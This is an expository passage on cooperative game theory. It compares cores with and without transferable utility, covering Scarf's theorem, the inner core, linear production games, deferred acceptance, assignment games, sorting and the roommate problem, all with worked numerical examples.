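For TU games, Scarf's condition is equivalent to the Bondareva–Shapley condition. If every coalition in a balanced collection can reach its part of a payoff list a, multiplying by the weights and adding shows that a totals at most Σ λ(S) v(S). If this sum is no more than v(N), the grand coalition can reach a. If the inequality fails for a minimal balanced collection, some payoff list gives each of its coalitions exactly v(S) but totals more than v(N), so the grand coalition cannot reach it.

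Scarf's theorem needs a different proof, because the sets V(S) can have any shape and linear programming no longer applies. Shapley's version of the proof uses Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling the corners of small triangles inside a large one. With three players, it works roughly as follows:

1. Let each point of a large triangle stand for a starting list of payoffs. From each one, raise everyone's payoff at the same rate until no coalition could go any further, and record a coalition that can only just reach the final list.
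2. Divide the large triangle into small ones and label each corner with the coalition recorded there.
3. Sperner's original lemma finds a small triangle whose corners have the labels 1, 2 and 3. Shapley's generalisation finds one whose labels form a balanced collection of coalitions.
4. Make the small triangles smaller and smaller. In the limit, there is a single list that every coalition in a balanced collection can reach and that no coalition can improve on for all its members.

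Scarf's condition then guarantees that the grand coalition can reach this list, so the list is in the core.

Shapley also proved that exchange economies meet Scarf's condition. He again averaged the bundles that each trader would hold in different coalitions. The proof requires only quasi-concave utility, meaning that an average of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. If each bundle gives a trader at least aᵢ, so does the average. Markets in divisible goods therefore have a non-empty core under fairly general conditions, whether or not utility is transferable.

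### Why failing Scarf's test proves nothing

Without payments, the musicians' game fails Scarf's test. Every pair can give both members at least 1, so it can reach its part of (1, 1, 1), but no arrangement gives all three musicians 1. The core is also empty in this case.

If the duos change so that musicians 1 and 2 get 2 each when they play together, and any duo with musician 3 gives each player 1, the list (1, 1, 1) still breaks Scarf's condition, for the same reason. But this game has a stable outcome, (2, 2, 0), because neither 1 nor 2 can do better with anyone else.

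Scarf's condition covers every list that a balanced collection can reach, including lists that some group would block. In the changed game, musicians 1 and 2 would block (1, 1, 1), so it does not matter that the trio cannot reach it. In the original game this does matter, because no duo can improve on (1, 1, 1) for both its members, and the musicians could settle on it if the trio could reach it.

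*Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores* (Bonnisseau and Iehlé, 2007) therefore checks only lists at the outer edge of what coalitions can reach, where no coalition could make all its members better off. This is enough to show that the changed game has a core. All lists the three pairs can reach give musicians 1 and 2 at most 1 each, so none is at the edge.

More importantly, Bonnisseau and Iehlé let the weights of a coalition's members vary with the payoff list, so they can reflect different rates of exchange at different points on a curved frontier. Scarf's test gives all members of a coalition equal weight, as they have when utility moves one for one. Louis Billera allowed unequal weights in 1970 but kept them fixed for each coalition. Bonnisseau and Iehlé's condition requires the grand coalition to be able to reach a payoff list whenever some mixture of the coalitions' weights at that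 list equals the grand coalition's weights. The grand coalition's weights come from the efficient list found by raising or lowering everyone's payoff by the same amount.

Predtetchinski and Herings (2004) independently developed a closely related condition, Π-balancedness, and proved that an NTU game has a non-empty core if and only if it meets this condition. This result is a counterpart to the Bondareva–Shapley theorem for NTU games.

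To see why such a condition can be necessary, suppose c is in the core, and let x be a list at the outer edge. If coalition S can reach x, at least one of its members gets no more from x than from c, because otherwise S would block c. We can therefore choose weights for S that make x worth no more than c. For the grand coalition, we choose weights that make each of its efficient lists worth exactly as much as c. If a mixture of the coalitions' weights equals the grand coalition's, then x is worth no more than c at those weights. But if the grand coalition could not reach x, we would have to lower everyone's payoff to get to an efficient list worth the same as c, so x would be worth more than c, which is a contradiction. The grand coalition can therefore reach x.

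This argument finds the right weights from a known core outcome, which limits its practical use. Someone who does not know whether the core is empty would have to search through all possible rules for choosing weights. The theorem is more useful for proving results about classes of games. Song, Liu and Cui (2026), in *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility*, use the result of Bonnisseau and Iehlé to study markets where people can commit only part of their resources to a coalition.

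A stricter condition may be easier to check. An NTU game is ordinally convex if, whenever two coalitions S and T can both reach a list of payoffs, either their shared members or their combined members can reach it too. *Convex and Exact Games with Non-transferable Utility* (Csóka, Herings and colleagues, 2010) shows that such a game has a non-empty core, as does every smaller game among some of its players. The three-voter game without payments is ordinally convex. For example, if {1, 3} and {2, 3} can both reach a list, either voter 3 gets at most 0, which voter 3 can secure alone, or all three can reach it by choosing y.

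### When a small payment removes indifference

Scarf's theorem guarantees only that the weak core is non-empty, where a coalition blocks an outcome only if all its members strictly gain. The earlier vote between (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) passes Scarf's test, but its strong core is empty because voter 1 is indifferent between the two options.

With TU, the weak and strong cores coincide, because a member who gains can pay part of the gain to each of the others.

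This argument doesn't need perfect transferability. Even if nine tenths of every payment were lost in transfer, the others would still receive something and would strictly prefer to join. Bhattacharya (2025), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, discusses the general condition, known as non-levelness. It requires that if any one member's payoff is lowered from a list on the edge of V(S), every member can then be made better off than in the lowered list. The frontier may curve, but it cannot have flat sections where one member's loss does nothing for anyone else.

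Bhattacharya contrasts a couple who pool their income with a couple on a date. If one partner gets less income than the household could provide, the couple can share the missing amount so that both gain. If one person enjoys a date less than they could, it may be impossible to pass the missing enjoyment on to the other.

When utility can't be transferred, the weak core can include wasteful outcomes. Suppose two players can each get 2 by cooperating and 0 alone. The payoffs (1, 2) are in the weak core, even though player 1 could get 2 without reducing player 2's payoff. Player 2 already has the highest possible payoff, so no coalition can make both players strictly better off. If they could transfer utility, they could split the missing unit, and (1, 2) would not be stable. A modeller who uses the weak core without transfers should therefore check separately that its outcomes are not wasteful.

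### Stability under imagined transfers: the inner core

The inner core is a stricter test for NTU games. It contains the outcomes that players can reach without transfers and that no coalition could block even if its members could transfer utility at some fixed set of rates.

To apply it, give each player i a positive weight λᵢ, the value of one unit of that player's utility in an imaginary common currency. Kaneko and Wooders set out the corresponding TU game, which Shapley introduced in 1969 for a rule that divides gains:

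v_λ(S) = the maximum of Σ λᵢaᵢ over all lists a in V(S)

A list a in V(N) is in the inner core if there are weights λᵢ for which Σ λᵢaᵢ ≥ v_λ(S) for every coalition S. Any such list is also in the ordinary core, because a coalition that could make all its members better off without transfers would have a higher weighted total.

Suppose the flatmates who can choose between (7, 3) and (2, 6) find a third apartment worth 4 to each, and both get 0 if they do not agree. The third apartment is in the core because each of the others is worse for someone. To be in the inner core, it would have to satisfy two conditions:

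- 4λ₁ + 4λ₂ ≥ 7λ₁ + 3λ₂, which means λ₂ ≥ 3λ₁
- 4λ₁ + 4λ₂ ≥ 2λ₁ + 6λ₂, which means λ₁ ≥ λ₂

No positive weights satisfy both conditions. At any rate of exchange, the flatmates would do better to choose one of the other apartments and compensate whoever likes it less.

A coin toss between the first two apartments would also beat the third, since it gives an average of (4.5, 4.5). But the inner core can exclude outcomes that no coalition can improve on, even with lotteries. Suppose three players can divide 3 units in any way. Each pair can also secure 3 for one member and 0 for the other: player 1 gets the 3 when paired with player 2, player 2 when paired with player 3, and player 3 when paired with player 1. The equal division (1, 1, 1) is in the core because every pair would leave one member with nothing, even if it used lotteries. With transfers, preventing every pair from doing better would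 require λ₂ ≥ 2λ₁, λ₃ ≥ 2λ₂ and λ₁ ≥ 2λ₃. Together these give λ₁ ≥ 8λ₁, which is impossible for a positive weight.

An outcome in the inner core can become unstable if real payments are allowed. In the three-voter game, (10, 10, 0) is in the inner core with weights of 1, 1 and ½. At those rates, option y is worth only 7.5 to voter 3, which is too little to win over an ally who gets 10 from x. With real money, all three weights are 1, voter 3 can offer up to 15, and the core is empty. The inner core requires only that *some* rates keep an outcome stable, and these need not be the rates at which people could pay each other. Kaneko and Wooders find the step from V to v_λ hard to interpret for much the same reason, because the weights have no defined meaning in the original game.

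### Producing things from pooled resources

Linear production games show how much a guarantee of stability can depend on payments. In the TU version, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1975, players pool resources to make products and sell them at fixed prices. A coalition's worth is the most it can earn from its members' resources.

Linear production games, in which players pool resources to make products for sale, always have a nonempty core, and linear programming finds a point in it. The dual of the grand coalition's problem gives each resource a price, such that the resources needed for a product cost at least as much as the product sells for. If each player is paid for their resources at these prices, the payments add up to v(N), the most the grand coalition can earn, by the duality theorem. A coalition that leaves can earn no more than its resources are worth at the same prices, which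 is what its members are already paid, so they cannot all gain.

Suppose a chair needs one plank and one hour of work and sells for 10. Player 1 has three planks, and players 2 and 3 have one hour each. Together they can make two chairs and earn 20. One plank is left over, so planks have a price of 0 and hours a price of 10, which gives the payoffs (0, 10, 10). Owen's method does not find every stable division. The payoffs (10, 5, 5) are also in the core, because player 1 and either worker get 15 between them and would earn only 10 by leaving.

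*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) studies people who pool resources for public goods and cannot compensate each other. For example, they might have to divide a transport budget between a long bus line that reaches the suburbs and a short one that runs often through the centre. Everyone in a coalition shares the same goods, but each person may value them differently.

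The core of this game is non-empty if nobody assigns a negative value to any of the goods. The proof again combines part-time coalitions, adding together the plans that the coalitions in a balanced collection would carry out, each multiplied by its balancing weight. The combined plan fits the grand coalition's budget. Each player gets at least the payoff they had in their own coalitions, plus whatever value they get from the plans of coalitions they did not belong to. This extra value cannot be negative because no good has negative value to anyone, so the game meets Scarf's condition.

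The proof fails if a player dislikes a good that others want. In Martínez Mori and Toriello's example, three players each have one unit of money, which they can spend on two goods, say a stadium and a park. Each unit spent on the stadium is worth ⅔ to players 1 and 2 and −⅔ to player 3. Each unit spent on the park is worth ⅓ to everyone.

Players 1 and 2 can spend their two units on the stadium and get 4/3 each. To stop them from leaving, a joint plan must give at least one of them 4/3, and since they have the same tastes, it must spend at least one unit on the stadium. The best such plan for player 3 spends one unit on the stadium and two on the park, which gives player 3 a payoff of 0. But player 3 can get ⅓ by leaving and spending one unit on a park, so the core is empty.

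Payments would solve the problem. The three players could spend everything on the park, which is worth 1 to each of them, and player 3 could pay ⅓ to each of the others. The payoffs would be (4/3, 4/3, ⅓), and no coalition could improve on them. Payments are only just enough, because the players would get the same payoffs if 1 and 2 built their stadium and 3 built a separate park.

Even when a core is certain to exist, checking whether a particular plan belongs to it may be hard. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that this check is co-NP-complete for their games, even if there is only one resource and nobody dislikes any good, so no method can always do it quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A planner could easily confirm that a given group would gain by leaving, but might have to examine a huge number of groups to be sure that none would.

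## Matching people across two sides, with and without payments

Many markets have two sides, such as workers and firms or buyers and sellers, and every deal needs one participant from each. If each participant can have only one partner, stability is much easier to check than in a general cooperative game. A larger coalition can only split into pairs and single participants, so if it can block an outcome, some pair or single participant in it can too. With ten workers and ten firms, this means checking 100 pairs and 20 single participants instead of more than a million coalitions.

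Two-sided matching has two standard models. In the marriage model, an NTU game that Gale and Shapley introduced in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), participants rank one another and cannot make payments. In the assignment game, a TU game that Shapley and Shubik introduced in *The Assignment Game I* (1971), each pair produces a surplus that the partners can divide as they like. In both models, a matching is stable if nobody would prefer to be alone and no two people could both do better by pairing with each other, with payments between them if the model allows these.

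### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists by giving a procedure that finds one, called deferred acceptance. With workers applying to firms that have one job each, it works as follows:

1. Each worker applies to their favourite firm.
2. Each firm holds the best application it has received so far, without committing to it, and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected worker applies to the next firm on their list, and step 2 repeats.
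4. When there are no more applications to make, each firm hires the worker whose application it holds.

An example in Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) has three workers and three firms. Worker 1 ranks the firms B, A, C, and workers 2 and 3 both rank them A, B, C. Firms A and C rank the workers 1, 2, 3, and firm B ranks them 3, 1, 2.

| Round | New applications | A holds | B holds | C holds | Worker turned away |
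|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to B, 2 to A, 3 to A | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 2 | 3 to B | 2 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to A | 1 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 4 | 2 to B | 1 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 5 | 2 to C | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |

Three workers and three firms need at most five rounds. With n on each side, the maximum is n² − 2n + 2.

Worker 2 ends up with firm C and would prefer A or B, but both rejected worker 2 for someone they like better. In general, a worker who prefers another firm to their own must have applied there earlier and been rejected for a candidate the firm preferred. A firm only replaces the application it holds with one it likes better, so no worker and firm can both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

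The procedure also gives every worker the best firm they could have in any stable matching. Suppose instead that a firm turns away a worker whom it employs in some stable matching. The first time this happens, let firm F turn away worker 1 in favour of worker 2. So far, the only firms to have turned worker 2 away are ones they could not have in any stable matching, so worker 2 prefers F to every other firm they could have in one. In the stable matching where F employs worker 1, worker 2 must then be somewhere worse, and F would rather have worker 2. F and worker 2 would block that matching, which contradicts its stability. If firms make the offers instead, the result is the best stable matching for every firm.

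Deferred acceptance uses only rankings, so how strongly anyone prefers one partner to another does not affect the match. According to Roth, the clearinghouse that has placed American doctors in their first hospital jobs since 1952 adopted a procedure equivalent to the version in which hospitals make the offers.

### Surplus and prices

With payments, the strength of preferences matters. Suppose three buyers each want one of two houses, which are worth nothing to their sellers. The surplus from a sale is then the house's value to the buyer.

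| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Buyer 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Buyer 3 | 4 | 6 |

Let aᵢⱼ be the surplus when buyer i gets house j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if that sale takes place and 0 if not. The matching with the highest total surplus solves a linear program:

maximise Σ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where each buyer gets at most one house and each house goes to at most one buyer

The program also allows fractions, such as half a house, but some solution without fractions is always at least as good. Here buyer 1 should get house B and buyer 2 house A, for a total of 20. The dual program finds the payoffs:

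minimise Σ uᵢ + Σ vⱼ, where uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ for every buyer i and house j, and no payoff is negative

Buyer i's payoff is uᵢ, and the payoff of house j's seller is vⱼ, which here equals the price. The condition means that no buyer and seller receive less in total than they could produce by trading with each other. By the duality theorem, the lowest total payoff that meets all these conditions is also 20, so the best matching produces exactly enough to cover these payoffs. A stable outcome therefore always exists.

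In the example, prices must be high enough that buyer 3 doesn't buy, so house A must cost at least 4 and house B at least 6. Buyer 2 must want A, so A can cost at most 8 and at most 3 more than B. Buyer 1 must want B, so B can cost at most 2 more than A. The lowest stable prices are 4 for A and 6 for B, and the highest are 8 and 10. Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of an assignment game coincides with the solutions of the dual program and with the prices at which supply equals demand.

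A matching is stable in the TU model exactly when no other matching has a higher total surplus. Wolansky (2020), in *Semi-discrete Optimal Transport*, describes the TU model as the only known model in which stable matchings solve a maximisation problem in this way. Equivalently, a matching is stable exactly when no set of matched pairs can raise the total surplus by exchanging partners in a circle.

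Deferred acceptance has a counterpart with prices. *General Matching Games* (Garrido-Lucero and Laraki, 2025) describes auctions by Demange, Gale and Sotomayor in which prices rise until no group of goods has too many buyers. For the two houses, both prices start at 0. Buyers 1 and 3 want house B, so its price rises to 2, where they like A just as much. Three buyers are now competing for two houses, so both prices rise together until buyer 3 drops out, with A at 4 and B at 6. These are the lowest stable prices, so they give the buyers their best stable outcome, just as deferred acceptance gives the proposers their best stable matching.

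### What does not depend on payments

Wolansky describes a model that covers matching both with and without payments. Each possible pair has a set of reachable payoffs, which is a half-space when partners can pay each other and has a single corner when they cannot. Scarf's theorem guarantees a stable matching for a wide range of sets between these two cases, provided the market has two sides. When any two people in one group can pair up, a stable matching may not exist.

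**The best outcome for one side is the worst for the other.** Gale and Shapley give an example with three stable matchings. With workers and firms in place of their men and women, the rankings are:

| Worker | Ranking of firms | Firm | Ranking of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | C, B, A | B | 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | A, C, B | C | 1, 3, 2 |

Every worker's favourite firm ranks that worker last. Of the three stable matchings, one gives all the workers their first choice, one gives all the firms theirs, and one gives everyone their second choice.

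In general, stable outcomes form a lattice, which means any two can be combined into a third. Roth gives an argument for the marriage model that Donald Knuth attributed to John Conway. Given two stable matchings, each worker chooses the firm they prefer of the two they are matched with. Two workers never choose the same firm, because the firm would prefer one of them and could block one of the matchings with that worker. The choices therefore form a matching, which is also stable. If each worker instead takes the firm they like less, the result is another stable matching, which is at least as good for every firm as either original.

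With payments, the same is true of stable prices. In the housing example, prices of 7 for A and 6 for B are stable, and so are 6 and 8. Taking the higher price for each house gives 7 and 8, taking the lower gives 6 and 6, and both pairs are also stable. Galichon, Samuelson and Vernet (2022), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems*, derive the lattice property for both models from one result about substitutes. For models with payments, they also show that adding participants to one side lowers the range of stable payoffs for that side and raises it for the other. Without buyer 3, the lowest stable prices would be 0 for both houses, so buyer 3 raises the sellers' minimum payoffs without buying anything.

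McVitie and Wilson proved in 1970 that, in the marriage model, a person who is unmatched in one stable matching is unmatched in all of them, provided nobody is indifferent between two options. A rural hospital that cannot fill a post therefore gains nothing if the clearinghouse switches to another stable matching.

With payments, the corresponding result is that anyone who is unmatched in one stable outcome gets a payoff of 0 in every stable outcome. Every stable outcome shares out the highest possible total surplus. In a second stable outcome, each pair from the first must still receive at least its own surplus, or it would block. Those surpluses add up to the whole total, so nothing is left for anyone who was unmatched in the first. Who is matched can still differ between stable outcomes if there is a tie. If two identical buyers want one house, either can buy it, but only at a price that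 leaves the buyer with no gain.

Demange and Gale (1985) proved the lattice and single-person results for a more general model with payments, in which people need not value money linearly. The results therefore cover many of the NTU cases that arise from income effects. A modeller who cares only about these properties need not show that utility is transferable.

When workers apply to firms under deferred acceptance, no worker can gain by misreporting their ranking of firms, whatever the others do. Dubins and Freedman (1981) and Roth (1982) proved this.

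Buyers in the assignment game have the same guarantee if sellers receive the lowest stable prices. At those prices, each buyer pays the amount of surplus the others lose because of that buyer's presence. Without buyer 1, the best matching would produce 14, by selling A to buyer 2 and B to buyer 3. With buyer 1 present, the others' part of the matching produces only 8, so buyer 1 pays the difference of 6. Buyer 1 keeps the total surplus of the chosen matching minus 14. Buyer 1 cannot change the 14, and reporting truthfully leads to the matching with the highest total, so a lie cannot help.

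The other side can sometimes gain by lying. In the housing example, the seller of A could raise the price of the house from 4 to 7 by claiming to need at least 7. Roth proved that, in the marriage model, no rule that always selects a stable matching makes truth-telling safe for everyone. Suppose worker 1 prefers firm A and worker 2 prefers firm B, but A prefers worker 2 and B prefers worker 1. If the rule gives the workers their first choices, A can leave worker 1 off its list. The only stable matching for the reported preferences then gives both firms their first choices. If the rule favours the firms, a worker can gain in the same way by listing only their preferred firm.

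Payments do matter when several people on the safe side collude. In the five-round example, workers 1 and 3 miss their first choices because worker 2 competes with them before ending up at C. If worker 2 applied only to C, worker 1 would get B and worker 3 would get A. Worker 2 would gain nothing, and without payments no group of workers can misreport so that every member gains. But if workers 1 and 3 each paid worker 2 a small sum, all three could gain. A clearinghouse that relies on truthful rankings therefore has a reason to ban side payments between applicants, as well as between applicants and employers.

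### Private information

These results assume that firms know what each worker is worth to them. Li (2026), in *Lone Wolves and Lattices in Bayesian Matching with Transfers*, shows that the results can fail if workers know something about themselves that firms do not. Li's example has two firms and one worker, who is equally likely to be type X or type Y, and the firms cannot tell which. The table gives the value of each match before wages.

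| | Worth of job at A to worker | Worth of worker to A | Worth of job at B to worker | Worth of worker to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 6 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Type Y | 8 | −3 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the worker works at firm A for a wage of 2. Firm A expects a worker of unknown type to be worth 2.5, so its expected profit is 0.5. Firm B could attract type X with any wage above 0, but it would lose money on type X. To attract type Y as well, it would have to pay more than 9, and it expects a worker of unknown type to be worth only 4.5. Firm B therefore makes no offer, and the match is stable.

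But if the worker starts at B for a wage of 4, that match is also stable. Type Y would pay A almost 3 to move there, but A would lose 3 by hiring type Y. To attract both types, A would have to pay more than 6 for a worker it expects to be worth 2.5.

Firm A thus earns 0.5 in one stable outcome and is unmatched in the other, which is impossible with complete information. The lattice property also fails, because no outcome gives both firms the better of their two payoffs. Stable outcomes also need not maximise the total, which averages 9.5 at A and 9 at B. Adverse selection causes these failures. Each type of worker is keenest to join the firm that wants it least, so a firm that makes a low offer attracts the wrong type.

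The same example works without wages. If the worker is at A, only type X wants to move to B, and B does not want type X. If the worker is at B, only type Y wants to move to A, and A does not want type Y. The two models differ in which conditions are enough to prevent the problem. Without payments, it is enough that every type of a given worker ranks the firms in the same order. The same people are then unmatched in every stable matching, and the lattice property holds.

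With payments, it is not enough for all worker types to rank the firms in the same order. If two types both prefer A to B, but one by 1 and the other by 5, B can offer a wage that attracts only the first. Li therefore requires every type to prefer one firm to another by the same amount. Under this condition, a firm that is unmatched in one stable outcome earns nothing in any other. The corresponding result for workers can fail, but only when firms' values satisfy certain exact equations. For example, a firm may be indifferent between leaving a post empty and paying 3, the lowest wage that every type would accept. A worker who would accept 1 then gains 2 if hired and nothing if not.

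The difference reverses under a weaker condition, in which a type that is keener on a firm is also worth at least as much to that firm, and one worker's type reveals nothing about another's. With payments, the lattice property then holds whenever all stable outcomes leave the same people unmatched. Without payments, a similar condition based on rankings ensures that the same people are unmatched in every stable outcome, but the lattice property can still fail. A result about private information in one model may therefore not hold in the other.

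### Testing a matching with and without payments

Even with complete information, the two models can select different matchings. Echenique and Galichon (2021), in *Ordinal and cardinal solution concepts for two-sided matching*, compare them by writing down what each person would lose by changing partners. Number the workers and firms so that worker i is matched with firm i, and assume that everyone prefers any partner to none. Let Rᵢⱼ be what worker i would lose by moving to firm j, before any payments, and Sᵢⱼ what firm j would lose by taking worker i instead of its own worker. A negative loss is a gain. The matching is:

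- **NTU-stable** if max(Rᵢⱼ, Sᵢⱼ) ≥ 0 for every i and j. At least one of the two would not gain from the change.
- **No-trade stable** if Rᵢⱼ + Sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every i and j. Neither of them could gain enough to compensate the other.
- **TU-stable** if there are payments Tᵢ from each firm i to its own worker for which Rᵢⱼ + Sᵢⱼ ≥ Tⱼ − Tᵢ for every i and j.

In the last condition, worker i gives up the payment Tᵢ by leaving, and firm j saves Tⱼ by letting its worker go. No-trade stability is the special case in which all payments are zero, so people could pay each other but nobody has to pay to keep a partner. A no-trade stable matching is therefore stable in both models.

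A matching can be stable with payments but unstable without them. In Echenique and Galichon's first example, worker 1 is with firm 1, worker 2 is with firm 2, and everyone gets 0. If worker 2 moved to firm 1, both would get 1, but worker 1 and firm 2 would be left with each other and get −2 each. Without payments, worker 2 and firm 1 leave their partners because both gain and neither bears the others' losses. With payments, the original matching is stable because its total payoff is 0, compared with −2 for the alternative. For example, worker 1 can pay firm 1 one unit and firm 2 can pay worker 2 one unit. Worker 2 and firm 1 then have 1 each, so they have nothing to gain by matching with each other.

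Their second example has the same structure as the example above with three stable matchings. Each person gets 2 for their first choice, 0 for their second and −1 for their third. The matching in which everyone gets their second choice is stable only without payments. It is NTU-stable because in any other pair one person would get −1. Yet everyone would prefer a lottery in which all six possible matchings are equally likely, which gives each person an average of ⅓. A coin toss between the workers' favourite matching and the firms' favourite would be better still, with an average of ½.

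No pair can arrange such a lottery, because it decides everyone's partner and all six people have to agree to it. This is an exception to the rule that only pairs matter, so a modeller who thinks the whole group could commit to a lottery should not rely on pairwise stability. With payments, no lottery is necessary. Each of the two favourite matchings has a total of 3 and the middle one has a total of 0, so the middle one is not TU-stable.

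**The same matching, but only payments hold it together.** In a third example, both models select the same matching, and it is the only stable one in each. These are the payoffs before any payments, with the worker's first and the firm's second:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Worker 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Worker 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Workers 2 and 3 are matched with their favourite firms, which also like them best, so worker 1 is left with firm 1. Worker 1 would gain 2 by moving to firm 2, which would lose 1. Firm 2 refuses if payments are banned, but if they are allowed, worker 1 could offer it 1.5 and both would gain. Firm 1 can prevent this by paying worker 1 one unit to stay. Allowing payments therefore changes what people earn but not who works where, so comparing only the matchings would miss the difference.

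Whether to model a job market with or without payments can depend on when pay is set. Echenique and Galichon note that economists treat the American market for new doctors as one without payments because hospitals set salaries before the match. If hospitals and doctors negotiated pay and positions together, as happens in most labour markets, the TU conditions would be more relevant, provided that doctors valued money linearly.

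### What rankings can and cannot reveal

As with the three voters, we cannot tell from rankings alone whether payments would upset a stable outcome. Echenique and Galichon prove that every NTU-stable matching is no-trade stable for some utility numbers that fit everyone's ranking. At least one person in every alternative pair would lose, so we can choose numbers that make all the gains small and all the losses large. If a market has several stable matchings, one set of numbers works for all those in which nobody has the same partner as in any other stable matching. Whether this is possible for the rest is an open question.

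It is not always enough to keep the original numbers and give some people more weight than others. Suppose workers 1 and 2 and firms A and B each get ½ from their current partners, who are other people. The four new pairs they could form would give the following payoffs:

| New pair | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff | Weights needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and A | 1.01 | 0 | A's weight is at least 1.02 times worker 1's |
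| 2 and A | 0 | 1 | Worker 2's weight is at least A's |
| 2 and B | 1 | 0 | B's weight is at least worker 2's |
| 1 and B | 0 | 1 | Worker 1's weight is at least B's |

In each pair, one person would lose, so nobody moves without payments and the current matching is in the core. But the last column, read from the bottom up, requires worker 1's weight to be at least B's, B's to be at least worker 2's, worker 2's to be at least A's, and A's to be at least 1.02 times worker 1's. No positive weights satisfy all four conditions, so the matching is not in the inner core, which allows imagined transfers at fixed rates.

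### How much a ban on payments can cost

Echenique and Galichon also prove that the loss in total utility without payments, measured as the ratio of the best total to the best stable total, can grow faster than any chosen power of the size of the market. This can happen even though no individual's utility can exceed a fixed limit K. The result still holds if some people's utility counts for more than others', as long as everyone's weight stays above a fixed minimum.

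The proof uses a market with n people on each side, in which a first choice is worth K and all other partners are worth almost nothing. The rankings are cyclic, like those of the three workers and firms. Adding one pair sets off enough rejections to leave only one stable matching, in which nearly everyone gets a partner from the middle of their list. Each of these people gets 1/(2nᵍ⁻¹), where g can be as large as one likes. A coin toss between a matching that favours one side and one that favours the other would give each of them K/2 on average. With n = 10, g = 4 and K = 1, each would get 0.5 from the coin toss, compared with 0.0005 from the stable matching.

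Echenique and Galichon are cautious about this result because comparing a sum of utilities in a model without transfers to a sum in the TU model does not seem right to them. If people cannot exchange utility, a higher total does not mean that everyone could be better off. The lottery in the proof partly avoids this objection, since nearly everyone would prefer it to the stable matching. But the market is a worst case, built to make the ratio large, and the theorem does not estimate the loss in any actual market.

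### Sorting: does like match with like?

Payments can also reverse who matches with whom. Suppose there are two workers, one high-skilled and one low-skilled, and two firms, one high-quality and one low-quality. A pair of high types produces a surplus of 8, a mixed pair produces 7, and a pair of low types produces 2.

If every pair must split its surplus equally, each participant gets 4 in the high pair, 3.5 in a mixed pair and 1 in the low pair. Everyone prefers a high partner, so the two high types choose each other and the low types are left together. This is the only stable matching, and its total surplus is 10.

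With payments, the stable matching has two mixed pairs, for a total of 14. For example, each high type could get 4.5 and each low type 2.5, which leaves everyone better off than under the equal split. The high types would together get 8 instead of 9 if they paired up, and the low types would get 2 instead of 5. The division can vary, but the high types must together get at least 8 and at most 12.

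The low types succeed because they gain more from a high partner. Replacing a low partner with a high one raises a low type's surplus from 2 to 7, but a high type's only from 7 to 8. A low type can therefore afford to offer more.

Gary Becker stated the general condition for TU in 1973. Like matches with like if, for any higher and lower type on each side,

surplus(high, high) + surplus(low, low) ≥ surplus(high, low) + surplus(low, high)

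If the inequality is strictly reversed, high types match with low types. Here the left side is 10 and the right side is 14. The condition follows because a TU-stable matching maximizes total surplus, so two pairs cannot raise their total by exchanging partners. Without payments, the inequality is irrelevant. With fixed shares, like matches with like whenever everyone gets more from a higher-type partner, as in the equal split.

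Legros and Newman (2007) found a condition, generalised increasing differences, that also covers the cases between these two. Suppose a high firm and a low firm could each employ the low worker, who would receive the same payoff u from either. Each firm has a maximum payoff it could offer the high worker while keeping at least as much as it would with the low worker. If the high firm's maximum is at least as large as the low firm's, for every u and every choice of higher and lower types, then like matches with like.

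The table applies it to the example with u = 1, the amount the low worker gets in the low pair under the equal split.

| | Firm | Keeps with the low worker | Can offer the high worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| With payments | High | 7 − 1 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| With payments | Low | 2 − 1 = 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Equal split only | High | 3.5 | 4 |
| Equal split only | Low | 1 | 3.5 |

The low firm outbids the high firm when payments are allowed, so the condition fails, but the high firm can offer more under equal splits. When utility is fully transferable, u cancels out and the condition reduces to Becker's.

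When payments are possible but limited, sorting depends on what each pair produces and how easily each type can pay. If partners start from an equal split, the mixed pairs are stable only if the low types pay the high types at least one unit in total. If the low types have no cash, the high types will match with each other, even though the mixed pairs would produce 4 more units.

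## Pairing within one group, hiring teams and trading in networks

A two-sided market in which everyone has at most one partner always has a stable outcome, with or without payments. A stable outcome is not guaranteed when anyone can pair with anyone, when firms hire teams, or when firms both buy from and sell to one another. In these settings, whether one exists can depend on whether payments are allowed.

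### Roommates

Gale and Shapley used the name "roommate problem" for the task of dividing a single group into pairs. In their example with four people, A, B and C each have a different first choice among the three, and all of them rank D last. The table adds numbers to this example. Each row lists what one person gains from each possible roommate, and living alone is worth 0.

| | A | B | C | D |
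|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to A | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain to B | 1 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Gain to C | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Gain to D | d | d | d | – |

The preferences of A, B and C form the same circle as those of the three musicians choosing duos, so without payments no matching is stable. Whichever two of them live together, one would rather live with the third, who is left with D and would prefer to switch.

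With payments, any two of A, B and C produce 3 together, and D produces d with anyone, so the best total is 3 + d. To stop A, B and C from leaving in pairs, each pair needs at least 3, so the three need at least 4.5 in total. A stable outcome therefore exists exactly when 3 + d is at least 4.5, or d is at least 1.5. For example, if d is 2, A can live with B and pay B 0.5, and D can live with C and pay C 1.5. A, B and C then have 1.5 each, D has 0.5, and no two people can do better together. Without payments, how much D wants a roommate doesn't affect whether a stable outcome exists.

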